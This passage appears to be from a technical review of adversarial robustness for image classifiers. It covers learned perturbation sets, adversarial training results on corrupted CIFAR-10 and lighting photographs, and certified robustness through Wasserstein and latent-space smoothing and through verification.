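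In a high-dimensional code, there can be a gap between the average and worst case even without a narrow spike. A random code with 500 standard normal numbers has a length of about 22, but each number is typically around 1. An attacker with a radius of 28 can set one number to 28 and the rest to zero. Random sampling would practically never produce such a code, so we can infer very little from a good average about the image it decodes to.

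Wong and Kolter measure the largest distance between x̃ and any member of the set, which they call the overapproximation error. This error is difficult to interpret because a large value may come from legitimate variety or from examples that the set should not contain. For instance, a set of rotations should contain both a digit turned 45 degrees to the left and the same digit turned 45 degrees to the right, even though the two are far apart.

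The theorems apply to a pair only if the CVAE reconstructs that pair well with a small KL divergence. Researchers can check this on new images, but only for the kinds of change they have collected examples of. A set learned from fog and blur is not guaranteed to approximate rain. Wong and Kolter trained on the most severe level of each CIFAR-10 corruption, so the theorems don't guarantee that the set includes milder versions.

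### Choosing the radius

Wong and Kolter choose the radius after training. For every pair in a held-out validation set, they compute the distance between the encoder's mean and the prior's mean in the prior's units, and they take the largest:

ε = max over pairs of ‖(μ_e − μ_p)/σ_p‖₂

A Locus Lab post demonstrates this on a single CIFAR-10 frog with twelve corruptions. The largest distance is 10.6, which the post rounds up to a radius of 11. The ball then contains the encoder's mean for every corrupted frog, so the set approximates each one at least as well as the decoded mean does. The post recommends choosing the final radius on held-out pairs because a radius fitted to the training pairs may be too small for new images.

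Because the rule takes a maximum, a few unusual pairs can determine the radius. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the rule gives a radius of 28, although half of the encoder's means lie within 3.9.

The choice deliberately favors a larger set. A set that is too small leaves out real changes, so a model may appear robust without being able to handle them. Wong and Kolter consider it preferable for a threat model to err by being too large, even though the attack can then use images that no real change would produce, which makes the model appear less robust than it is. People who set norm-ball radii usually favor smaller sets.

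A large set is easier to justify for testing than for training, because a model trained on an oversized set has to keep the same prediction on images that may no longer show the object. At the full radius of the set learned from the Multi-Illumination photographs, for example, attacks begin to cast shadows dark enough to obscure objects. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy at smaller radii too, as Wong and Kolter do.

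### Sets learned without pairs

Paired images are easy to obtain when software corrupts a photograph or a motorised flash changes the lighting in an empty room. They are much harder to obtain for a busy street in sunshine and in snow, because the cars and pedestrians move between photographs. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, avoid this problem by learning from two unpaired collections, such as traffic signs on sunny days and other traffic signs in snow.

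Their set has the same form as Wong and Kolter's. A generator G(x, δ) changes image x according to a nuisance parameter δ, which serves as the latent code, and the set contains its outputs for all allowed δ. Training compares whole collections of images instead of individual ones. If P_A is the distribution of sunny images and P_B the distribution of snowy ones, the generator should turn random draws from P_A, combined with random values of δ, into images distributed like P_B.

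This objective alone doesn't preserve labels. Suppose each collection is half stop signs and half yield signs. A generator that turned every sunny stop sign into a snowy yield sign, and every sunny yield sign into a snowy stop sign, would match the snowy collection perfectly. Only the design of the network discourages such swaps. Robey and colleagues use MUNIT, an existing image-translation method that combines autoencoders with GANs. It encodes an image's content and conditions separately, then changes only the conditions.

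Without pairs, there is also no x̃ for measuring an individual image's approximation error. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the generator reflects natural conditions. To test how much its quality matters, they saved copies of one generator after between 10 and 4,000 training iterations and trained classifiers with each. The earliest copy produced random noise and gave almost no benefit, and the classifiers became more robust as the generator improved. They don't fit the radius to data either. Each nuisance number ranges from −1 to 1, with two numbers for small images of digits and eight for larger photographs.

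Robey and colleagues' method is flexible. They learned a generator on some ImageNet classes and used it to train classifiers for others. They also combined two changes, such as low contrast and fog, by applying one generator to the output of another. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) includes this work and later applies MUNIT to more data sets, including tissue slides and satellite images. Wong and Kolter argue that paired examples allow a generator to learn more targeted and complex changes. That seems right where pairs exist, since each x̃ is an example of how its particular x should change.

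*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) builds a perturbation set without examples of a specific change. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose latent code has separate parts for coarse features, such as the pose of a face, and fine features, such as its colouring. To build the set for x, the method first searches for a code that reproduces x, then keeps the coarse part and replaces the fine part with others that StyleGAN can generate.

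Changing the fine features preserves the label only if they are irrelevant to it. This assumption is reasonable for a classifier that detects smiles but would fail for one that detects hair colour. Gowal and colleagues say that relevant and irrelevant features can rarely be separated perfectly, partly because people don't always know which changes should affect the label. Their attack also covers only part of the set they define. It draws a few fine codes at random and searches within an l_infinity distance of 0.03 around each, so the images it can reach differ from run to run. Wong and Kolter object that this makes it unclear what the set captures.

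Adversarial examples can also be generated without starting from an original image. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from people. They train a GAN that generates an image from a class and a random code, then search near that code for one whose image the classifier gets wrong. A penalty keeps the code close to its starting point so that the search doesn't return the same image every time, and a second classifier helps keep the image in its intended class.

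This attack has no original image x, so there is no set S(x) and no original label to reuse. Song and colleagues instead showed each result to five crowd workers and took a majority vote. The vote matched the intended digit for 88.8% of the images that fooled one certified MNIST network, but for only 57.3% when that digit was 1. The certificate still holds because it covers only small pixel changes to real digits. Human checking is feasible for a test of this size but not for adversarial training, which needs new attacked images at every step.

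Later work often uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's latent code using the autoencoder from a pretrained diffusion model, so it doesn't need paired examples or have to train a new generator. The decoder tends to produce smooth, coherent changes rather than pixel noise, but the method doesn't restrict them to a particular kind, such as fog.

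*SCA* (2024) and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) both report that earlier attacks in latent space often distort what the image shows. *SCA* tries to prevent this by recovering easily edited noise maps from the original image and guiding the edits with a multimodal language model. *NatADiff* (2025) describes attacks of this kind as unconstrained, unlike those that search a bounded set of pixel changes. Unconstrained attacks are meant to leave the visible class unchanged, but a model's robustness to them can't be certified without a defined perturbation set.

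*CNS-Bench* (2025) gives the researcher more control by adding small trainable modules to a diffusion model, each acting as a slider for one kind of change, such as a type of weather. Its stated requirements are that severity should be adjustable and that the change should neither alter the features that define the class nor drastically change the object's shape. However, a slider that is active throughout denoising strongly affects the image's content, so its timing matters as well as its strength.

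*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also uses a latent ball for geometric changes. It limits the l_2 length of a shift in a generator's latent space, which allows it to apply randomized smoothing there. For changes of meaning, it instead counts how many yes-or-no concepts in the image's description have flipped.

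## Training and testing with learned sets

PGD can search a learned set because, as Locus Lab points out, the generator and the classifier together form one deep network that maps a latent code to a label. At each step, the attack backpropagates through the classifier and then the generator to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the code, and moves the code a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.

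In Locus Lab's demonstration, the attack blurs a CIFAR-10 image of a frog, and an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. The attack searches only images from the generator, so it can't add arbitrary pixel noise unless the generator can produce it.

Adversarial training then proceeds as it does for norm balls, with the generator's weights fixed. On CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter trained with seven steps of length 5.6 in a ball of radius 28, and tested with 50 steps, each a twentieth of the test radius. The generator took 22 hours to train on one graphics card, and adversarial training took another 28 hours.

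They also trained classifiers on random samples from each learned set, with no attack. Comparing these with the classifiers trained against an attack shows how much of any improvement comes from the generator alone.

### Digits with a known perturbation set

Wong and Kolter used MNIST to test the generator rather than a classifier. They learned two perturbation sets that can also be defined exactly, so that they could check the generator against those definitions. One set consists of l_infinity noise with radius 0.3. The other consists of geometric changes: rotations of up to 45 degrees, scaling by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and a random position in a 42 by 42 frame.

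The table gives the mean squared error between a real changed digit and three members of the learned set: the closest and farthest ones that a search could find, and a random one.

| Learned set | Closest | Random | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, unlimited examples per digit | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Geometric, five examples per digit | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Geometric, one example per digit | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
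| l_infinity noise, fully connected network | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| l_infinity noise, convolutional network | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

These errors can't be on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, where noise of at most 0.3 would give even the unchanged digit a squared error below 0.09 per pixel. The figures make sense if Wong and Kolter divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.31, as is common for MNIST. Two digits that don't overlap in the larger frame would then differ by about 1, which makes 0.11 a fairly close match. For uniform noise, the unchanged digit would have an error of about 0.32, the same as a random member of the learned noise set. The best member the search found has an error of 0.25, only about a fifth lower.

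Noise is hard to learn because each pixel changes independently, so no short code can describe it the way one number describes a rotation. To get reasonable samples of noise, Wong and Kolter had to reduce the weight of the KL term in training to 0.01, and the KL divergence rose to around 600, compared with 22 for the geometric changes. This difficulty hardly matters in practice, since the exact l_infinity ball can be defined in one line.

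The geometric result is encouraging because one changed copy of each digit was enough for a close match, although the farthest member of that set lies further away. But the generator contains five spatial transformers, which are modules built to rotate, scale and shift an image, so it only had to learn which transformation to apply. A generator for fog has no such module.

In *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (2021), Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues tested whether the learned geometric set helps a classifier. They added generated digits equal to 30% of the training data and measured accuracy on digits with random combinations of the three changes. Accuracy rose from 21.9% with ordinary training to 39.4%. Their own method, which uses no examples of changed digits and searches directly over the six numbers that define a transformation, reached 41.4%.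 The learned set did better on rotations alone (87.9% against 84.9%) and worse on shifts alone (45.4% against 53.0%). Learning the set from examples therefore seems to bring little advantage when a formula for the change exists.

### Twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10

The main experiment uses changes that have no such formula. Wong and Kolter took the twelve blur, weather and digital corruptions from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, leaving out the three noise corruptions, which resemble norm-ball noise. The twelve corruptions gave 600,000 training images and 120,000 test images. Wong and Kolter kept Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation out of training to test the classifiers on unseen corruptions.

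In the table, "real" means accuracy on the twelve corruptions as the benchmark software produces them, and "unseen" means accuracy on the other three. The last three columns give accuracy under attack within the learned set.

| Training method | Clean | Real | Unseen | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
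| Real corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from learned set | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacks within learned set | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 39.5% | 34.4% | 16.8% |
| l_2 adversarial training | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 20.6% |
| l_infinity adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 60.2% | 50.7% | 23.6% |

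Adversarial training within the learned set beats training on the real corruptions in every column. (In their prose, Wong and Kolter compare 66% for the first method with 17.8% for the second, but those figures come from different radii. The gap is 66.1% to 37.2% at radius 3.9, and 55.6% to 17.8% at radius 10.2.)

Most of the improvement on real images comes from the generator. Training on its random samples gives almost the same accuracy as training on attacks, on both the twelve training corruptions and the three unseen ones. Attacks mainly improve worst-case accuracy, adding 3 points at radius 3.9 and 12 at radius 10.2.

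Imitation corruptions make better training data than real ones, probably in part because they are more varied. The benchmark supplies twelve fixed versions of each picture, while the generator also produces intermediate forms, such as images partway between fog and blur. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that networks trained directly on corrupted images tend to memorise those corruptions and fail on new ones. Memorisation can be only part of the explanation here, since training on the real corruptions raised accuracy on the unseen ones from 68.1% to 85.0%.

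Locus Lab contrasts these results with norm-ball training, where robustness usually reduces clean accuracy. Training with the learned set gives clean accuracy 4 points higher than training on real corruptions, but 0.6 points lower than ordinary training.

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that the last three rows of the table are not a fair comparison. AugMix, which trains on random blends of simple image operations, and the two norm-robust models never see the benchmark's corruptions during training. Wong and Kolter also had to retrain AugMix because no CIFAR-10 model was available, and their copy performed worse than the published one, a known problem with the official code. Even so, all three methods reach 80% to 83% on the unseen corruptions, not far below the 85.0% from training on twelve related ones.

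A high score within the learned set doesn't show that a model copes well with actual corruptions. On real corruptions, the l_infinity model scores 71.2%, far below the 87.7% of the model trained on them. Under the latent attack at radius 3.9, however, the l_infinity model scores 50.7% and the corruption-trained model only 37.2%. A plausible explanation is that the latent attack finds subtle patterns in the generator's output as well as severe fog or blur, and norm-ball training protects against subtle patterns.

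### What the latent radius means

The three test radii are percentiles: they contain a quarter, half and three quarters of the encoder's means for real corrupted images.

Wong and Kolter found that each of the twelve corruption types occupies its own range of distances from the origin, so reducing the radius does not simply give milder versions of all twelve. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but it leaves out frost, fog, snow, glass blur and elastic distortion. The 66.1% result at radius 3.9 therefore mostly concerns blur and compression, and provides little evidence about weather.

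The table also covers only part of the set. Wong and Kolter trained at the full radius of 28 but published attack results only up to 10.2, and a quarter of the real images' codes lie beyond that radius. If the attack works properly, the model's accuracy under attack at radius 28 can't be higher than its 55.6% at 10.2, and it may be much lower.

Radii from different generators aren't comparable. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) note in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* that the same nominal radius can allow different amounts of change for different images and models, because the prior network sets the scale. A latent radius of 10.2 therefore can't be interpreted without the generator's weights, whereas an l_infinity radius of 8/255 means the same thing in every paper.

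### Lighting in real rooms

The third experiment uses the Multi-Illumination photographs instead of synthetic corruptions, and the task is to label every pixel with its material. Wong and Kolter trained the generator on random pairs of photographs of the same scene, because no lighting direction counts as the unchanged original. They tested on 30 scenes held out from training.

The table gives the percentage of pixels assigned the correct material. Here the balls with the three radii contain 50%, 75% and 100% of the codes for real lighting changes.

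| Training method | Real lighting | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting direction | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| All real lighting directions | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random samples from learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Attacks within learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Adversarial training again gives the best accuracy under attack. Its gain over training on real photographs grows from 1.4 points at the median radius to 8.3 points at the full radius. With only 30 test scenes, the smaller gain could be due to chance.

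But on real lighting, training on the photographs works best, beating adversarial training by 3.5 points. Random samples from the generator do worse than real photographs in every column. So the improvement in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to the one data set with natural changes, and someone who expects normal variation in lighting rather than an adversary would do better here to train on the photographs without the generator.

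Attacks at the full radius can hide objects in shadow, so some of the errors at radius 17 may be on pixels whose material nobody could identify. Part of the 8.3-point gain may come from better guesses about those pixels.

All of these models mislabel more than half the pixels, even without an attack. Wong and Kolter trained them only on photographs at the lowest resolution, 125 by 187 pixels, to limit computation. They also extended the generator to 500 by 750 pixels, which raised its approximation error from 0.006 to 0.009.

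### Testing inside the training generator

In both experiments, the same generator supplies the training attacks and the test attacks. If its fog is slightly unrealistic, the classifier learns to handle that unrealistic fog and scores higher on the test. The other models weren't trained on the generator's output, so they don't get this advantage. A fairer test would train a second generator on separate pairs and use it to attack every model, but Wong and Kolter didn't report such a test.

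On CIFAR-10, the method passes an independent check on real corruptions from the benchmark, with 90.3% accuracy on new images with the training corruptions and 89.9% on unseen types. These figures are averages, and no adversary chose the worst corruption for each image. The unseen corruptions are also closely related to the training ones. Wong and Kolter chose one unseen type from each of the three categories they trained on, and Gaussian blur, for example, looks much like defocus blur. The check therefore supports the claim that learned sets improve average accuracy on similar corruptions, while the claim about worst-case robustness depends on the generator.

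The evidence for robustness also comes from a single attack, PGD. For the Wasserstein ball, accuracies measured with projected Sinkhorn fell sharply once others wrote stronger attacks. The risk is smaller here because projection in the latent space is exact, but PGD has to optimize through a deep generator as well as the classifier, and it may miss latent codes that fool the classifier. Nobody seems to have published a stronger attack on these models or an independent replication of the CIFAR-10 and lighting experiments.

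### Reuse and criticism

Others have mostly reused the generators on smaller problems. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues trained new ones for single changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, such as brightness, fog or shear, which slants a digit. In one experiment they compared four classifiers on sheared digits from the generator:

| Training method | Ordinary digits | Generated sheared digits |
|---|---|---|
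| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% |
| Adversarial training on pixel changes | 97.0% | 79.5% |
| Random samples from a learned model of the change | 97.2% | 96.5% |

The last method, from Robey and colleagues, was the only one of the four that used information about the change. As on CIFAR-10, random samples were enough to raise average accuracy by a large amount. But this test also uses images produced by a generator.

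Wu, Tagomori and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind Wong and Kolter's theorems on learned sets may not hold in practice, so they want people to inspect both the generated changes and any failures found in testing. A failure can mean that the classifier is wrong or that the generator has produced a bad image, and only inspection can show which. Their shear generator later became a test problem in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), still with MNIST digits.

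*Learning Image Perturbations from Examples*, a 2021 Stanford student project by Sheng and Wu, shows how easily a learned set can include unintended changes. They adapted the released implementation to learn rotations and reduced the latent code from 784 numbers to one. In their example, increasing that number gradually rotated a 6, as intended, but also blurred and distorted it. They reduced the distortion by adding a penalty that pushed the latent code for a double rotation toward twice the code for a single one. This worked because they already knew how rotations combine, whereas no such rule is known for snow.

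Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*. They describe Wong and Kolter's sets as tied to predefined image transformations, which is true of the software-generated CIFAR-10 corruptions but not of the lighting photographs. They also object more generally that autoencoders only approximately recover an image after encoding it, and they suspect that this is why earlier methods with latent perturbations failed to improve accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They instead use normalizing flows, which are generative networks with an exact inverse. A ResNet-18 trained with attacks in the flow's latent space reached 96.6% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Their method doesn't need pairs of original and altered images, but it gives up control over the kind of change, so it can't produce a set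 for fog specifically.

Calian and colleagues go further and say that most methods beyond norm balls, including Wong and Kolter's, do poorly on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They report no measurements for Wong and Kolter's models, and 90.3% at the highest severity is not a poor result. The criticism is fairer if it is about data, since Wong and Kolter trained on pairs made from the same corruptions.

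Their own method, AdversarialAugment, needs no corrupted examples. It takes an existing network that outputs images, such as one for compression or for increasing resolution, and searches for small changes to the network's weights that make its output hard to classify. A similarity check rejects images that have changed too much. Combined with AugMix and a related method, DeepAugment, it reduced the average error on CIFAR-10-C to 7.8%, compared with 10.9% for AugMix and 8.1% for DeepAugment. These figures average over the whole benchmark, so they aren't comparable with Wong and Kolter's results at the highest severity, but they suggest that one can get much of the benefit on common corruptions without collecting pairs.

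More recent work uses generators only for testing, which avoids the problem of training and testing with the same one. *CNS-Bench* uses a diffusion model to apply changes such as snow to images of ImageNet classes, then tests existing classifiers on the results. Among models with the same architecture, more labelled pretraining data improved robustness, and self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without labels, improved it further. A classifier built from a diffusion model was less robust to snow and cartoon styles than the conventional classifiers, even though diffusion models generate such images well. The benchmark's images are much larger and more realistic than CIFAR-10's, but it measures accuracy at set strengths of each change and doesn't search for the worst change.

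## What can be proved for Wasserstein and learned sets

Even a strong attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof. Several methods for proving one existed by 2019, but researchers had designed and tested them for norm balls, and Wong and colleagues found that they couldn't simply replace the norm ball with a Wasserstein ball in these methods.

### Why pixel intervals fail

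Most of these methods carry an interval for each pixel through the network. They need the intervals to handle ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A unit is linear if its input has the same sign over the whole set, so the method loses no precision there. If the interval includes both signs, the method must allow for both cases, which loosens the bounds.

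Even a small Wasserstein ball can allow a single pixel to change completely. In a uniform grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, halfway between black and white, each pixel holds 1/1024 of the mass. Moving all of one pixel's mass to its neighbour turns the first pixel black and the second white, and the resulting image is a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.001 from the original. At a radius of 0.001, every pixel's interval therefore runs from black to white.

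The attacker can make only one such change, but separate pixel intervals don't account for the shared budget. Together they allow every possible image, so they can't certify any useful classifier, since it would have to give every image the same label. The intervals are still informative at smaller radii. A certificate for l_infinity changes of up to 2/255 also covers Wasserstein changes to this grey image up to a radius of about 0.000015, because no pixel can gain or lose more mass than the attacker moves. But that radius is more than 6,000 times smaller than the 0.1 that Wong and colleagues used in their attacks.

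Another part of the certificate carries over well. The method they considered also needs the maximum of a linear function of the pixels, Σ_j y_j z_j, over all images z in the ball, where the weights y_j come from the network. Wong and colleagues add the entropy term again and obtain what they call the conjugate Sinkhorn iteration. It is projected Sinkhorn with each β_j fixed at λy_j, so the Lambert W step disappears. Each pixel i then divides its mass among the destinations j in proportion to

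exp(λy_j − ψC_ij)

which favours pixels with a high weight and penalises long moves. Only the price ψ remains to be found. The entropy term does no harm to the validity of the bound, since entropy is never negative here and including it can only raise the maximum.

In principle, the same calculation could replace the pixel intervals in the first layer, where each unit's input is also a linear function of the pixels, but it would have to be solved separately for every unit. Wong and colleagues left open whether an efficient method could avoid intervals.

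### Adding noise to flows

Levine and Feizi avoided the problem with randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a black box. Their method, Wasserstein smoothing, represents a change to an image by the mass that crosses each boundary between neighbouring pixels. Moving mass three pixels to the right gives three flows, one for each boundary it crosses.

When the row of ten pixels whose first five hold 0.2 each shifts one place to the right, 0.2 crosses each of the first five boundaries. These flows add up to 1.0, the Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted rows. Only one set of flows turns a given row into another, but many can turn one two-dimensional image into another, because mass can take different routes or even circle back to where it started. Levine and Feizi prove that the smallest total flow equals the Wasserstein distance, provided the distance mass travels is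 measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

Under that rule a diagonal move has length 2 instead of 1.41, so a guarantee at radius ρ implies one at radius ρ/√2 for straight-line distance. The description also needs only 1,512 numbers for an MNIST digit, one per boundary between adjacent pixels, while a full transport plan has 614,656 entries.

Since the total flow is an l_1 norm, Levine and Feizi could use an existing l_1 certificate. They add independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow and classify the resulting images. Let p_i(x) be the probability of class i under this noise. Their theorem requires that, for every other class j,

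p_i(x) ≥ exp(2√2·ρ/σ) · p_j(x)

If this holds, class i stays in the lead for every image within step-counting distance ρ of x. The proof has four steps:

1. Take the smallest set of flows that turns x into the altered image x′. Its total size is at most ρ.
2. Adding noise to x′ is the same as adding noise to x and shifting that noise by these flows.
3. Laplace noise has a density that falls off exponentially, so a shift of total size ρ changes the density at any point by a factor of at most exp(√2·ρ/σ).
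4. The probability of class i can therefore shrink by at most this factor, and a rival's can grow by at most the same factor. A lead of the factor squared survives both.

In practice, Levine and Feizi estimate a lower bound p on the leading class's probability and treat all the other classes as one rival. For straight-line distance, the certified radius is then

R = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p))

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.0115. The experiments use 10,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence, so even a unanimous vote only establishes that p is at least 0.9997, which limits R to about 2σ.

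### How far the Wasserstein certificates reach

The table gives the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers and their median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct class.

| Data set | Noise σ | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 |
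| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.7% | 0.000127 |

At the lowest noise level for each data set, the median equals the cap, so at least half of the images received a unanimous vote. More noise raises the cap but lowers the classifier's confidence, and the best compromise is σ = 0.01 on MNIST and 0.0002 on CIFAR-10.

Levine and Feizi also tried adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels and converting the l_1 certificate, using the fact that a Wasserstein ball lies inside an l_1 ball of twice its radius. The best median on MNIST was 0.0062, less than half the best median with flow noise. The conversion accounts for only a factor of √2. The rest of the difference arises because flow noise preserves larger features better. Suppose the total brightness of a k by k patch helps to identify a digit. Pixel noise adds a variance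 of k²σ² to that total. Flows within the patch cancel out, so flow noise adds only 4kσ², from flows across the boundary. For a patch ten pixels wide, that is 40σ² instead of 100σ². For patches less than four pixels wide, flow noise adds more variance than pixel noise.

These radii are tiny. In the handwritten "1" with forty white pixels, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.0132 can move about half of one pixel's brightness by one place. In a colour picture of average brightness, an attacker limited to 0.000223 can move about a third of the range of a single red, green or blue value by one place. Shifting the whole image by one pixel is a distance of 1, which is 76 times the median certified radius on MNIST and about 4,500 times the one on CIFAR-10. The proofs therefore don't cover the translations that motivated the threat model.

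Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with projected Sinkhorn. The classifier withstood larger changes than the ordinary network, the pixel-rounding network and the network certified for l_infinity, but the adversarially trained network did better against large changes. The median radius needed to fool their classifier was about a hundred times the certified one, and they called for better certificates and better attacks.

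Better attacks a year later suggest that much of this gap came from the weakness of projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10, dual projection fooled an undefended network on most images at radius 0.001, which is less than five times the best median certificate. The two figures come from different networks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how loose the certificates are.

Wang and colleagues applied Wasserstein smoothing to heartbeat recordings in 2023 and reported limited success. Smoothing the classifier with σ = 0.1 restored some accuracy on recordings that had fooled it before smoothing, provided the changes to them were small. Accuracy improved little beyond a Wasserstein distance of about 0.06, though a recording altered by that much still looked nearly the same as the original.

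Their certified radii warrant more caution than those of Levine and Feizi. With σ = 0.01, they report results for radii extending beyond 0.1, but they averaged only 100 noisy copies. Even if the predictions on all 100 agreed, the formula would support a radius of only about 0.012 at 95% confidence. Larger radii are estimates of what the smoothed classifier might withstand, not proofs.

### Adding noise to the latent code

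For learned sets, Wong and Kolter apply ordinary Gaussian smoothing to the latent code. They draw random codes, let the generator turn the original image into a changed one for each code, and classify the results. If the most common class has probability at least p, the vote cannot change within a latent radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the formula of Cohen and colleagues, again with all the other classes combined into one. The method doesn't need to propagate bounds through the generator or the classifier, so it works with large networks. Wong and Kolter used 10,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

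On the CIFAR-10 corruptions they report:

| Noise σ | Clean | Real corruptions | Unseen corruptions | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% | 86.7% (doubtful) | 39.4% | 0% |

The doubtful figure exactly matches the model's clean accuracy. If it were right, every clean image that the model classifies correctly would be certified at radius 2.7, yet more than half of them would no longer be certified by radius 3.9. The figure is probably a copying error, and the true value should lie between 39.4% and 86.7%.

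The zeros in the first two rows are at radii too large to certify at those noise levels with 10,000 samples. Even a unanimous vote supports a radius of at most 3.2σ, which is 2.7 for the first noise level, 3.9 for the second and 10.2 for the third. At the third level (σ = 3.19), a certificate at 10.2 was possible, but no image received the unanimous vote it required.

At radius 2.7, the best reliable figure is 66.1%, not far below the adversarially trained model's 72.1% accuracy under attack. But a ball this small excludes fog, frost and snow.

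For the lighting photographs, Wong and Kolter trained one smoothed model with σ = 6.90. It labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under real lighting. At radius 7.35, 12.4% of pixels had a certificate, while the adversarially trained model labelled 39.4% correctly under attack. They present the result as evidence that one can certify robustness to real-world changes to some degree, but the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy is well below the 45.2% reached by training on the photographs alone.

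A more basic limitation is that latent smoothing needs the original image and the latent code, because it adds noise to the code before the generator alters the image. Pixel smoothing can add noise directly to an altered image. A deployed system receives only the altered image, such as a foggy photograph. Passing that image through the generator adds a second change, and the certificate doesn't cover the result.

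The guarantee would carry over if applying two changes in a row were equivalent to applying one change whose code is the sum of theirs, as it is for rotations described by an angle. Training a CVAE doesn't enforce this. Wong and Kolter's certificates therefore show that, given the original image, a vote centred on one code gives the same result as votes centred on nearby codes. This is weaker than a guarantee for a classifier that receives only the changed image.

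### Verifying the generator and classifier together

To prove robustness for the classifier itself, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues treat the generator and classifier as one network and use a verifier to check whether any code in the ball leads to the wrong class. If none does, the classifier correctly labels every image in the learned set, and this guarantee has no sampling error.

Most verifiers can handle ReLU units exactly by treating the positive and negative cases separately. Image generators, however, usually end in sigmoid units, which map any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. Each output value has its own sigmoid, so an MNIST digit needs 784 and a CIFAR-10 picture needs 3,072. Earlier verifiers enclosed each curve between simple bounds without refining them. If those bounds were too loose, the verifier could return a false counterexample, in which some sigmoid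 has an output it could not produce from its input.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues use false counterexamples to decide where to tighten the bounds:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines.
2. Ask the verifier for a code that leads to the wrong class. If none exists even with these loose bounds, the proof is complete.
3. If the verifier finds one, compare each sigmoid's output in the counterexample with the true curve. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
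4. Otherwise, add a bent line that touches the curve at the offending input and excludes the false output. Then return to step 2.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −2 and 2. One valid upper line allows outputs of up to 0.67 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0.5. If the verifier uses 0.65 there, the procedure adds an upper bound that passes through 0.5, with a slope of 0.19 to the left and 0.25 to the right. The sigmoid never rises above this bound, but 0.65 does, so the verifier can no longer use that value. Extra bounds slow the verifier down, so the procedure tightens at most 30 sigmoids in the first round and doubles that limit each round.

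This refinement increased the certified radii only moderately. For sheared MNIST digits, with one pair of networks, the average certified radius was 0.104 with straight lines alone, 0.139 when the verifier also split the ReLU cases, and 0.157 with refinement. For fog on CIFAR-10, the radii were 0.219, 0.273 and 0.287. The method helped more on some ordinary norm-ball problems. On one sigmoid network for MNIST, adding refinement to an existing verifier raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96.

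They then tested ordinary classifiers on ten learned changes. For six of these changes, the table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images the method certified within 20 minutes per image.

| Data set and change | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
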